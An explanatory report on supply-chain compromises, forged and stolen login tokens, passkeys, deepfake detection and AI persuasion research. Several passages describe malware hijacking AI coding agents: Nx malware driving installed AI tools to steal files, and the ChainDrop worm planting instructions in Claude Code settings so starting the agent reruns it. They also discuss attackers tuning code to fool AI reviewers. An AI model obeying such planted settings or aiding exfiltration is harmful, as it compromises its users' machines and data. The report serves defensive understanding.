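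The largest burst came on 4 August, with a worm known as ChainDrop. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours, but *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (CSA Singapore, 2026) reports over 1,300 versions. The first package infected was keyv, a storage library with more than 100 million downloads a week.

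An attack on a registry can also lead to the theft of a signing key. In March 2026, the system OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, which had access to the signing certificate, downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, another npm package. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway.

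Six weeks later the TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and, through them, code repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the incident affected keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. The company found no malicious software signed with them. It had begun introducing stricter download rules after the Axios incident, but those two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI waited until 12 June to revoke the old Mac certificate because revoking it at once might have stopped customers from opening genuine apps.

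### New rules at the registry

npm tightened its rules in stages. Legit Security's *GitHub locks down npm* describes the changes to publishers' accounts after the 2025 worm, and GitHub has described the later ones:

| When | What changed | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | npm cancelled tokens that never expired, and publishers had to use a second login factor | Using a token stolen long ago |
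| May 2026 | Optional staged publishing: an automated system submits a release and a maintainer approves it | Publishing with stolen automation credentials alone |
| June 2026 | Important accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Taking over an account and using it at once |
| July 2026 | npm version 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default | Running malware the moment a package arrives |
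| July 2026 | GitHub's update tool waits three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes | Spreading before anyone notices |

Other projects had added protections earlier. PyPI, the registry for Python, has required a second login factor since January 2024, and pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, stopped running installation scripts by default a year and a half before npm did (Stephane Robert's blog compares them).

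The new defaults did not end the attacks. npm version 12, which turned off installation scripts by default, came out on 8 July (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). ChainDrop still spread through installation scripts four weeks later, probably because many computers had an older version. In a separate attack in July, on the AsyncAPI project, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, so turning off installation scripts would not have stopped it.

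### Provenance, Sigstore and short-lived credentials

Build provenance is a signed record of which source and which build system produced a file. On npm it usually comes with trusted publishing, which replaces stored passwords and tokens with credentials that last only minutes. A typical release works like this:

1. A maintainer marks a version of the source code for release, and a build service such as GitHub Actions fetches it.
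2. The build service issues a short-lived signed statement naming the project and the release procedure it is running.
3. npm compares the statement with the project's settings and grants temporary permission to publish. The project doesn't have to store a publishing token that somebody could steal.
4. The build service makes a new signing key. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the service's statement and issues a certificate for the key that is valid for about ten minutes.
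5. The build service signs a record containing the package's hash, the exact version of the source and the build procedure, then discards the key.
6. Sigstore enters the signature in a public append-only log, built on the same kind of hash tree as Certificate Transparency.
7. A careful user's software checks the package's hash, the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the package came from the expected project.

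A tool that required provenance would have rejected the malicious versions of Axios. The attackers published them by hand with a stolen token, and Likhith says the missing provenance was the clearest warning sign.

The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance because the attackers had got their code running inside the project's own release process. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls them the first documented malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Patch Day Alert, a security blog, notes that Sigstore's certificate correctly tied the packages to TanStack's real build procedure. Microsoft (2026) found the same problem in the AsyncAPI attack, where the official build procedure published packages from unauthorised source changes.

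With keyv, the attackers used the maintainer's GitHub account to add a malicious commit (a recorded change to the code) to the source, then let the normal release procedure run. The provenance record accurately named the malicious version of the source. Likhith comments that provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized". OSV's public vulnerability record, *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), also distinguishes the integrity of the build from that of the source.

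Only the first 11 ChainDrop packages went through the projects' own release procedures. The worm published the other 433 with stolen credentials. According to Microsoft, many of the worm's releases had no matching change in the public source. Requiring provenance could therefore have limited the spread considerably, even though it would have let keyv through.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. The publisher releases the source and specifies the compiler and settings. Independent parties then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day or the order in which a computer lists its files, because one different byte changes the hash.

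Comparing independent builds of the same source is the most direct defence against what happened at SolarWinds. A separate build from the clean source would have produced a different file from the one the company signed. But Orion's source was secret, so outsiders couldn't have made the comparison, and SolarWinds would have had to do it itself on a second, isolated system. The builders also need different tools, because if they all use the same tampered compiler, their results will match and all be wrong.

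The XZ Utils case is less clear-cut. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source repository, so someone could have found it by comparing the two. But release files often contained extra generated material, so a difference would not have seemed suspicious. Jia Tan could also have put the whole backdoor in the repository, and every independent build would then have reproduced it.

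The table compares the defences, assuming that someone performs the checks. Apart from the Axios result, its entries are inferences about what would have happened.

| Defence | Stolen key (Stuxnet) | Altered build (SolarWinds) | Malicious maintainer (XZ Utils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | Exposes files made outside the official build system | Fails if the intruder is inside that system | Accurately records the malicious source |
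| Public signing log | Shows the owner signatures it didn't make | The entry looks normal | The entry looks normal |
| Short-lived credentials | Leave little worth stealing | No effect | No effect |
| Reproducible builds | Expose a program that doesn't match its published source | Expose the alteration | No effect if the published source is malicious |
| Three-day wait | Helps if someone finds the malware in time | Too short: almost nine months | Too short: about five weeks |

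Signing and build defences don't protect against malicious source code, so somebody has to read the code and recognise what it does. Staged publishing doesn't help either if the maintainer who approves the release is the attacker.

### Where AI tools played a part

The clearest case is from August 2025, shortly before the first npm worm. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, and those versions stayed available for just over five hours. Kurmi (2025) found that the malware used AI tools already installed on victims' computers, including Claude and Gemini, to help search for and steal valuable files. This finding is strong evidence because it is based on what the malware did.

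The evidence that a language model helped write Shai-Hulud is weaker. Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that one did, based on the comments and emojis in the code, but people write those too. Even if the assessment is right, it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

Microsoft and Likhith both describe how the ChainDrop worm could also alter a project's settings for Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so that starting the agent would run the malware again. Using the agent to restart the worm doesn't show that AI planned or directed the attack.

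### What capable agents change

Whoever was behind the XZ Utils deception spent more than two years writing good fixes and answering emails to gain control of one project. An AI agent could do much of this work for many projects at once, under different names, for little more than the cost of computing. It couldn't shorten the wait by much, since maintainers trust people partly because they have been around for years, but an attacker running a hundred such contributors would need only one to succeed. This is inference, because Jia Tan appeared before agents could do such work, and nothing in the public record of the case points to AI.

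Agents also reduce the human effort needed to review code, which volunteers have little time to do. An agent could read every change to every package a company uses, rebuild each release and compare it with the repository. It could also test whether each release slows down logins, the symptom that led Freund to the XZ backdoor.

Automated checking has had mixed results so far. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, says its monitoring flagged the ChainDrop packages within minutes of publication. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that, a month later, npm's malware scanning missed four releases containing an already documented Shai-Hulud worm. Recognising a known worm should be much easier than judging a subtle change from a respected contributor.

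Attackers will also write code to get past the reviewer. Whoever changed keyv added a test that made the malicious part look intentional, then deleted it 21 minutes later. An attacker who knows which AI model a project uses for review could try different versions on the same model until one passed. Using several different reviewers would make this harder, and so would keeping some of their checks private.

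Review is most useful before anyone installs the package. The first public warning about keyv came 43 minutes after the malicious release, so a user who waited three days before installing new releases would have been safe. But waiting only helps if somebody examines the package in the meantime. Agents could examine thousands of small packages that no researcher watches, though they should do so on isolated machines and ignore any settings supplied with the code, because ChainDrop hid its instructions in a settings file.

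## How have login and identity systems been deceived?

An attacker who can log in as an employee can read the files and change the settings that employee has access to, without hiding malicious code in an update. In several of the largest intrusions of recent years, the attackers relied on forged or stolen proof of a login, so they did not need the victims' passwords.

### One key for every account

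An identity provider vouches for a user with a signed statement, often called an assertion. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) describes how organisations use assertions to let staff into cloud services through their existing login systems. The cloud service never checks the password or the second device itself, so it cannot distinguish a forged assertion with a valid signature from a real one.

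Whoever holds the provider's signing key can write a statement for any user. In a company with 10,000 employees and 50 connected services, up to 500,000 combinations of user and service depend on that key. Strong passwords and second factors don't help, because the forger skips the step that checks them.

A certificate authority has similar power over websites, but outsiders can check public logs for false certificates. Nobody publishes login statements, since a log of them would reveal who signed in where and when. Only the provider, the service and its customers can look for forgeries, in their private records.

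### Storm-0558, 2023

In May and June 2023, attackers forged login tokens with a Microsoft key and used them to read email at 22 organisations. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several assessments link it to the Chinese government. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents.

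The attackers also got into 503 personal accounts connected with those organisations. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand. After a major outage in 2021 linked to that process, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still in use.

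Even so, the key should not have opened any business mailbox, because businesses have a separate login system with its own keys. But customers had asked for a single list of both systems' public keys, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that checked tokens against it. For some applications, including email, the software checked that a listed key had signed the token but not that the key was valid for business accounts.

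With the key and this error, the attackers could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They used this access on only 22 organisations, and Microsoft believes they were selective partly to avoid detection.

The State Department was the first victim to notice, on 15 June. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the programs opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. The tokens passed every check, but the rule raised an alert because the pattern of access was unusual. The rule had given false alarms before, but staff investigated this one and contacted Microsoft the next day.

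Few if any of the other victims had paid for that log. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached, but it couldn't look back at what the attackers had done because Microsoft hadn't collected the log for customers who didn't pay for it. British investigators spent two days gathering victims' devices because they wrongly believed the attackers had stolen tokens from the devices. Microsoft itself had at first suspected ordinary stolen logins, and didn't recognise until 26 June that the tokens were forged.

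The board called the intrusion preventable and found that Microsoft did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key. The company had listed 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had used a quantum computer to break the key's mathematics. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a computer system fails. It had no evidence of a dump containing the key and soon realised the announcement was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024.

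Microsoft also suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion by the same group, though no direct evidence links the two incidents. The attackers had compromised the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft later bought. They captured one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network.

### Forged logins in customers' own systems, 2020

Three years earlier, attackers who got into many networks through a tampered SolarWinds software update had used the same kind of forgery. Many organisations ran an identity provider on their own servers and had configured cloud services to trust its signing key. Once inside such a network, the attackers could take the key and write their own assertions. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* reports that this let them impersonate existing users "with full authentication". Each stolen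 key worked only for one organisation's accounts, unlike the Microsoft key, which worked for nearly everybody's.

According to Claims Journal (2021), Microsoft president Brad Smith told Congress that forged assertions had harmed about 15% of the campaign's victims, and that the attackers had first needed access to the victims' systems. But a customer that removed the malicious update would still have been exposed until it also replaced the signing key. CISA was also investigating cases with similar signs of token abuse in which it had found no affected SolarWinds software.

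A forger creates the assertion outside the real identity provider, so the provider has no record of the login. CISA therefore advised organisations to look for cloud logins with no matching entry on their own login servers. This check works as long as the intruder can't also edit those servers' records.

Claims Journal quoted Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggesting that cloud companies were investing too little to guard against rare but severe failures "at the root of their security model". The quote appeared more than two years before Storm-0558 used the Microsoft key.

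### A stolen token: Salesloft Drift, 2025

Forging a token requires the signing key, but an attacker can instead steal an existing token. Many companies connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales, to Salesforce, a widely used customer database. An employee approves the connection once, and Drift keeps a token that represents the approval. Salesforce doesn't ask for a password or code each time Drift connects, because Drift has to work unattended.

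Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). They later reached Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. The attackers also opened a very small number of Google email accounts connected to Drift.

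The attackers presented genuine tokens to Salesforce, which returned the data those tokens allowed Drift to read. They had not broken into Salesforce itself. Better passwords or second factors for the customers' employees would not have prevented the thefts, which stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports a Google analyst's estimate that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably between 22 and 700, since companies don't always announce a theft and not every exposed company lost data. Many organisations were exposed because a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every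 organisation linked to Drift. AI agents that act for a company often hold the same kind of token.

### How passkeys defeat a fake login page

Most attackers have neither a signing key nor a supplier's tokens, so they usually use phishing, which means luring people to a fake login page. Requiring a code from a phone doesn't prevent this, because the victim types both the password and the code into the fake page, which passes them to the real site before the code expires. Both are correct, and the real site can't detect where the victim typed them.

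A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys that works for one website only. The login goes like this:

1. When the user registers, the device creates the keys. It stores the private key together with the site's address, and gives the site the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and asks the device for a key stored under that address.
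4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which the device checks itself.
5. The device signs the number and the address. The site checks the signature, the number and the address.

A fake site whose address differs from the bank's by one letter can get a random number from the bank and pass it to the customer's browser, but the browser will look for a passkey under the fake address and find none. If a device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the bank would reject it. An old signature is useless because the number changes every time. Muncaster (2026) points out in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that a break-in at the bank doesn't expose the customer's private key, because the bank stores only public keys.

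The user doesn't have to notice that the site is fake. This matters if AI agents can write more convincing messages than human fraudsters, because a convincing message doesn't change the address the browser reports. But the browser has to report the address correctly, and the site's owner has to control the real address. An attacker with a hijacked domain and a valid certificate for it, as in the registry hijacks of September 2026, would have the right address.

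A security key is a small separate device, often a USB stick, that stores passkeys in its own hardware. Phones and password managers can instead copy passkeys between a person's devices through an online account. This makes a lost phone less of a problem, but it makes the online account a trust anchor for all the passkeys in it.

### What passkeys leave open

A passkey protects the login but not the token the site issues afterwards, which browsers usually store in a small file called a cookie. Malware on the computer can copy the cookie, and Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that stolen cookies keep working even after the malware is gone.

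Enrolment is another weak point. A passkey proves only that the same device is being used again, so the site has to make sure the first passkey goes to the right person. If an attacker gets in with a stolen password and adds their own passkey, the site will accept it from then on.

People also lose their devices, so nearly every service offers a way to recover an account. If the service emails a recovery link, anyone who can read the email can get in, however secure the passkey is. At many companies, help desk staff restore access, and callers can deceive them.

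Most sites still accept a password from users who have a passkey, so an attacker can use a fake login page to tell them that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead.

### Device-bound sessions

Device-bound sessions partly protect against stolen cookies. After the login, the browser has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys and gives the site the public one. The private key can't leave the chip. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove that it can use the private key before it gets a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

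Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain why protecting login cookies from theft requires hardware. Sophisticated malware on a computer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, and no software can reliably stop it on any operating system. Their employer, Google, saw a "significant reduction in session theft" in the sessions it protected with device-bound credentials, though they give no figure. In May 2026, Google Workspace announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* that the protection was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows.

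Other websites have to add support themselves. Ackerman and colleagues list further gaps that Google is working on:

- When a user signs in to other services through an identity provider, the protection doesn't yet extend from the provider's session to theirs.
- Computers without a security chip can't use it.
- The browser creates a new key at sign-in, and some organisations want to tie the session to a key they already trust.

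The chip also doesn't help while the malware is running, because the malware can act through the victim's own browser. DigiNotar's intruders exploited a similar weakness when they used its signing keys without copying them. And a chip in an employee's laptop doesn't protect a token stored on a supplier's servers, as in the Drift case.

### What NIST requires at the highest level

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63, fourth revision, 2025) define three levels of assurance for logins. US federal agencies have to follow the guidelines, and many companies use them as a reference.

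| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of identity | One | Two different kinds | Two different kinds |
| Protection against fake sites | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Private key that can't be copied off its device | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Longest time before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
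| Longest idle time | No requirement | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

A security key combined with a password or PIN can meet level 3, but a passkey synced between devices can't, because its private key has to leave the device. Level 3 also requires the user to do something deliberate at every login, such as touching the security key, which makes it harder for malware to use the key unnoticed. At level 2, services generally only have to offer phishing-resistant logins, but federal agencies must require their own staff to use them.

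The 12-hour limit shortens the useful life of a stolen session, but still gives a thief time to read a lot of email. The three levels rate only the user's login, so even level 3 would not have stopped Storm-0558, which used forged tokens to bypass login.

### How many people use passkeys?

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use. In its survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one and 49% used them regularly when they could. These figures may be too high because the group promotes passkeys and ran the survey online.

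Passkey use is lower in records of actual logins. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) found that 93% of accounts at the participating companies could use a passkey, but only 26% of sign-ins did. Muncaster cites data from the password manager Dashlane for the year to June 2026, in which passkeys accounted for 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay.

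Workplaces show a similar gap. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations are introducing passkeys for employees, counting pilot projects. Yet 57% still rely on phishable methods for employees' main daily login. Even among security professionals, 43% log in to work with a password, according to a Yubico and Okta survey described in Pogorelec's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (2026).

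Governments are adding passkeys too. In September, the UK began offering them to the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*). Few services have made passkeys compulsory, so a fake page can often still ask for a password instead. One exception is the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, which has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan's users.

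## Can people still be recognised by voice, face or documents?

Even with sound cryptography, somebody has to decide who gets a passkey when an employee joins or loses a device. People make similar judgements when they approve an urgent payment outside the usual procedure.

### The Arup video call, 2024

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a "confidential transaction". According to Dezeen, it appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but set the doubts aside and joined a video call with people who appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) and other outlets that the fraudsters had used YouTube recordings of the real people to imitate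 their voices.

The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts. Business Insider reports that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, when they contacted headquarters. Arup said its internal systems were not compromised. The fraudsters didn't need to break into them, because an authorised employee made the payments.

The missing check was that call to headquarters. The video meeting seemed to confirm the message, but the same people were behind both. Several colleagues agreeing used to be good evidence because few criminals could find five convincing impostors, but with software, faking five colleagues costs little more than faking one.

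### Marks & Spencer, 2025

On 17 April 2025, intruders got into the systems of Marks & Spencer (M&S), a large British retailer, by impersonating someone who had access. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details" rather than simply asking for a new password (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Claims Journal reported that the individual was a third-party user, someone from outside the company.

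M&S noticed the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain it. Online sales stopped for weeks, costing roughly £10 million in profit per week, and the company estimated the total cost at £300 million before insurance. Norman said that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker has to succeed with only one of them.

Press reports said that the attackers had persuaded an IT help desk to reset a login. Norman didn't mention a help desk, and M&S gave the full details to the police but not to the public. Slides from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre list help-desk impersonation, but describe it as attackers posing as IT support staff rather than deceiving them. M&S already required a second login factor, so the weakness was most likely in the process for replacing or resetting one, though this is an inference.

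Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 break-in. According to the complaint, a caller told Cognizant's help desk that they had no password, and a worker gave them one without asking for proof of identity. Help-desk staff allegedly reset the second login factor too. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for limited help-desk work, not to manage Clorox's security. If the complaint is accurate, the caller didn't need a cloned voice or any other AI.

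### Remote workers from North Korea

A company first establishes who someone is when it hires them. For several years, North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names, mostly to earn money for their government.

In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired an impostor. It had held four video interviews, confirmed that the applicant looked like the photo on the application, and ordered a background check, which came back clean. But the applicant had used AI to alter a stock photo and was using a real American's stolen identity. Neither check connected the applicant to the name, because the interviewers compared the applicant's face with a picture the applicant had supplied, and the background check confirmed only that the American existed and had a clean record. KnowBe4's software caught the new employee loading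 malware onto the company laptop as soon as it arrived, and the company says it lost no data.

An American accomplice often receives the laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to log in from the United States. Christina Chapman of Arizona did this for workers at 309 American companies, using 68 stolen identities. The US Department of Justice says the scheme brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

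These cases are strong evidence that ordinary hiring checks fail, but weaker evidence about AI, because real people took part in the interviews and did the work. A stolen identity would also defeat many background checks even without an altered photo.

### How well do people recognise fakes?

Researchers have tested this with recordings of voices, photos of faces and short videos.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices from two short recordings of each person. A group of 304 listeners then heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so the listeners weren't just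 saying "same person" to every pair.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a larger test, run as an online game with fakes from 138 systems. For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed volunteers five-second muted clips of one person speaking, including clips from seven recent video generators. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) mixed new ChatGPT-made pictures of celebrities with real photos.

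| Study | Material | People | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 300 | 61% | 67% | 128 |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 1,768 | 71% | 64% | 135 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Muted video | About 118 | 53% | 76% | 129 |
| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrity photos | 115 | 32% | 70% | 102 |

Adding the percentage of fakes caught to the percentage of real clips accepted allows for differences in how suspicious people are. Someone who labelled 30% of clips fake at random would catch 30% of the fakes and accept 70% of the real ones, for a sum of 100. Guessing at any other rate also gives 100, and perfect judgement gives 200. By this measure, the people watching videos did better than the study's description of "near chance" suggests, but they caught only 25% of the fakes from the most convincing generator, for a sum of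 101.

Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Players recognised fakes about as well as before (73% then, 71% now), but their accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, though the two games used different recordings, which may explain part of the fall. If the researchers are right, help desks will also turn away more genuine callers.

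In the celebrity test, people who knew a face well were better at accepting its real photos but slightly worse at spotting the fakes. Putting two genuine photos next to the picture raised the share of fakes recognised to 56%. Colleagues who meet every day may know more about each other than fans know about an actor, but none of these four experiments tested colleagues. They also didn't test live conversations, in which a listener can ask questions and a fraudster can apply pressure. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used the openings of scam calls, and its listeners did worse than guessing, but there were only 22 of them.

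### Does training help?

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested super-recognizers, people with exceptional memories for faces, whom some police forces employ. Without training, they spotted 41% of synthetic faces, against 31% for typical viewers. In separate groups given five minutes of training on common errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that merges into skin, super-recognizers spotted 64% and typical viewers 51%. However, the trained typical viewers were still no better than guessing once the researchers accounted for the real faces they had wrongly called synthetic.

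*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 524 people. Before training, participants judged about 57% of single images correctly when the fakes came from a 2020 generator, and between 75% and 82% when they came from GPT-5. The GPT-5 images often looked too perfect. Teaching participants to spot GPT-5's faults raised their accuracy on its images from 82% to 94%, while general training barely changed it. The 342 people who returned five months later had kept their gains.

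The two studies got different results for the same generator, StyleGAN3. Guo's untrained participants were right about 65% of the time, whereas Gray's typical viewers did worse than guessing. The choice of pictures probably explains some of the difference. Gray's team left out faces with glasses or hats, and glasses are among the things StyleGAN3 most often gets wrong. In a separate test, Kramer's team adjusted the colour and blur of ChatGPT's pictures to match real photos, and people spotted only 20% of the invented faces. A fraudster can also discard the bad pictures and touch up the good ones, so the lower scores are the safer guide. A help desk also won't know which generator to train its staff on.

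### Software detectors

Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time on the voices in their game. Detectors do much worse on fakes from generators they weren't trained on. Shykula and colleagues took nine detectors trained on older face-swap videos and tested them on new videos. Each detector's score was the percentage chance that it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50. The best of the nine scored 70, and one fell from 94 on an older collection to 50 on the new one. Retraining one of them on a single newer generator raised its average score from 76 to 82, but using a different generator lowered it to 72.

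Fakes collected from social media are also hard to detect. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on one such collection from 2024, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) improved a free detector from 63% to 81% on this collection just by choosing better settings. The best commercial product reached 82%.

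Because fraud is rare, most of the callers that even a good detector flags at a help desk will be genuine. If 10 of 10,000 calls are fraudulent and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both fraudulent and genuine calls, it will flag nine or ten of the frauds along with about 500 genuine callers. Staff will still need another way to tell them apart.

### Persuasion

An impostor also has to persuade somebody to act. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published the largest comparison so far of AI and skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and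 then rated the proposal again.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

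AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

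In the experiments, no persuader pretended to be a particular colleague, asked for a password or tried to talk a trained employee out of a security rule. The AI's advantage disappeared at roughly human speed, which is how fast it would have to speak on the phone, so the results are more relevant to help desks that work by chat or email. But an AI that could match a champion debater on thousands of calls at once would still greatly help fraudsters, who now depend on a limited supply of good talkers. The effects on opinion had mostly faded when the researchers checked months later, but a fraudster would need to persuade someone only for the minutes it takes to reset a password.

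A company can make persuasion less effective by giving its staff less discretion. If the reset software requires approval from a second device, a help desk worker who believes the caller still can't complete the reset without that approval.

### Safer account recovery

That arrangement requires each employee to register at least two devices at the start, so that either one can approve a replacement for the other. It costs more, and a thief who takes a bag may get both. People who own only a phone have no second device to register. Anyone who loses every registered device needs another way to regain access, and attackers will target that method.

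One option is for the employee to name a colleague in advance, who confirms the request through their own login. An impostor would then have to deceive the colleague or break into that account as well. NIST's login guidelines allow recovery contacts of this kind, along with saved recovery codes and a repeat of the original identity check. But if the colleague relies on a video call to recognise the employee, a faked call could deceive them, as happened at Arup. Meeting in person, or using call-backs or code words agreed in advance, is safer. Colleagues can also collude, and a contractor may have no colleague who knows them.

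It also helps to notify the account's owner of the request at every address the service has, then wait a day or two before granting full access, so that the real owner has time to object. Similarly, npm stops important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a recovery. Employees who are locked out on the morning of a deadline will ask for exceptions to the delay.

### Enrolling people in person

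A fake video doesn't help an impostor who has to enrol in person. Applicants can show a passport, and most modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and photo, signed by the issuing state. A phone or reader can check that signature, which makes a chip much harder to forge than a scan sent by email. The official still has to compare the photo with the person's face, and trust the state not to have issued the passport to an impostor.

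Checking new employees in person would have made the North Korean scheme harder, since the worker would have had to travel or send an accomplice who resembled the stolen identity's owner. The objections are mostly practical. Remote companies may have no office near a new employee, and travel is hardest for disabled people and those in rural areas. Post offices or notaries could do the check instead, but they would become trust anchors.

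### Signed photos and recordings

Cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record to a photo or video that shows which device made it and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed.

A camera that signs its images will also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake, so the signed record proves where a file came from but not that the scene was real. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer made it sign an image it had not taken. Many websites also remove the records when users upload files. As long as most genuine recordings have no signature, people can't treat a missing signature as a warning. A signed record can also endanger a journalist's source if it identifies the device or the place.

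### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a human being without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood credentials*, with two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, can trace how the person uses it. One way to build it works like this:

1. A person shows the issuer, perhaps a government office, that they are real and haven't enrolled before.
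2. Their phone creates a secret number and gives the issuer a value computed from it, which the issuer adds to a list.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name and computes a pseudonym: H(secret, site name), where H is a hash.
4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the site that the pseudonym comes from a secret behind some entry on the list, without showing which entry.

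If someone tries to join the same site twice, the site receives the same pseudonym both times and can refuse the second attempt. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

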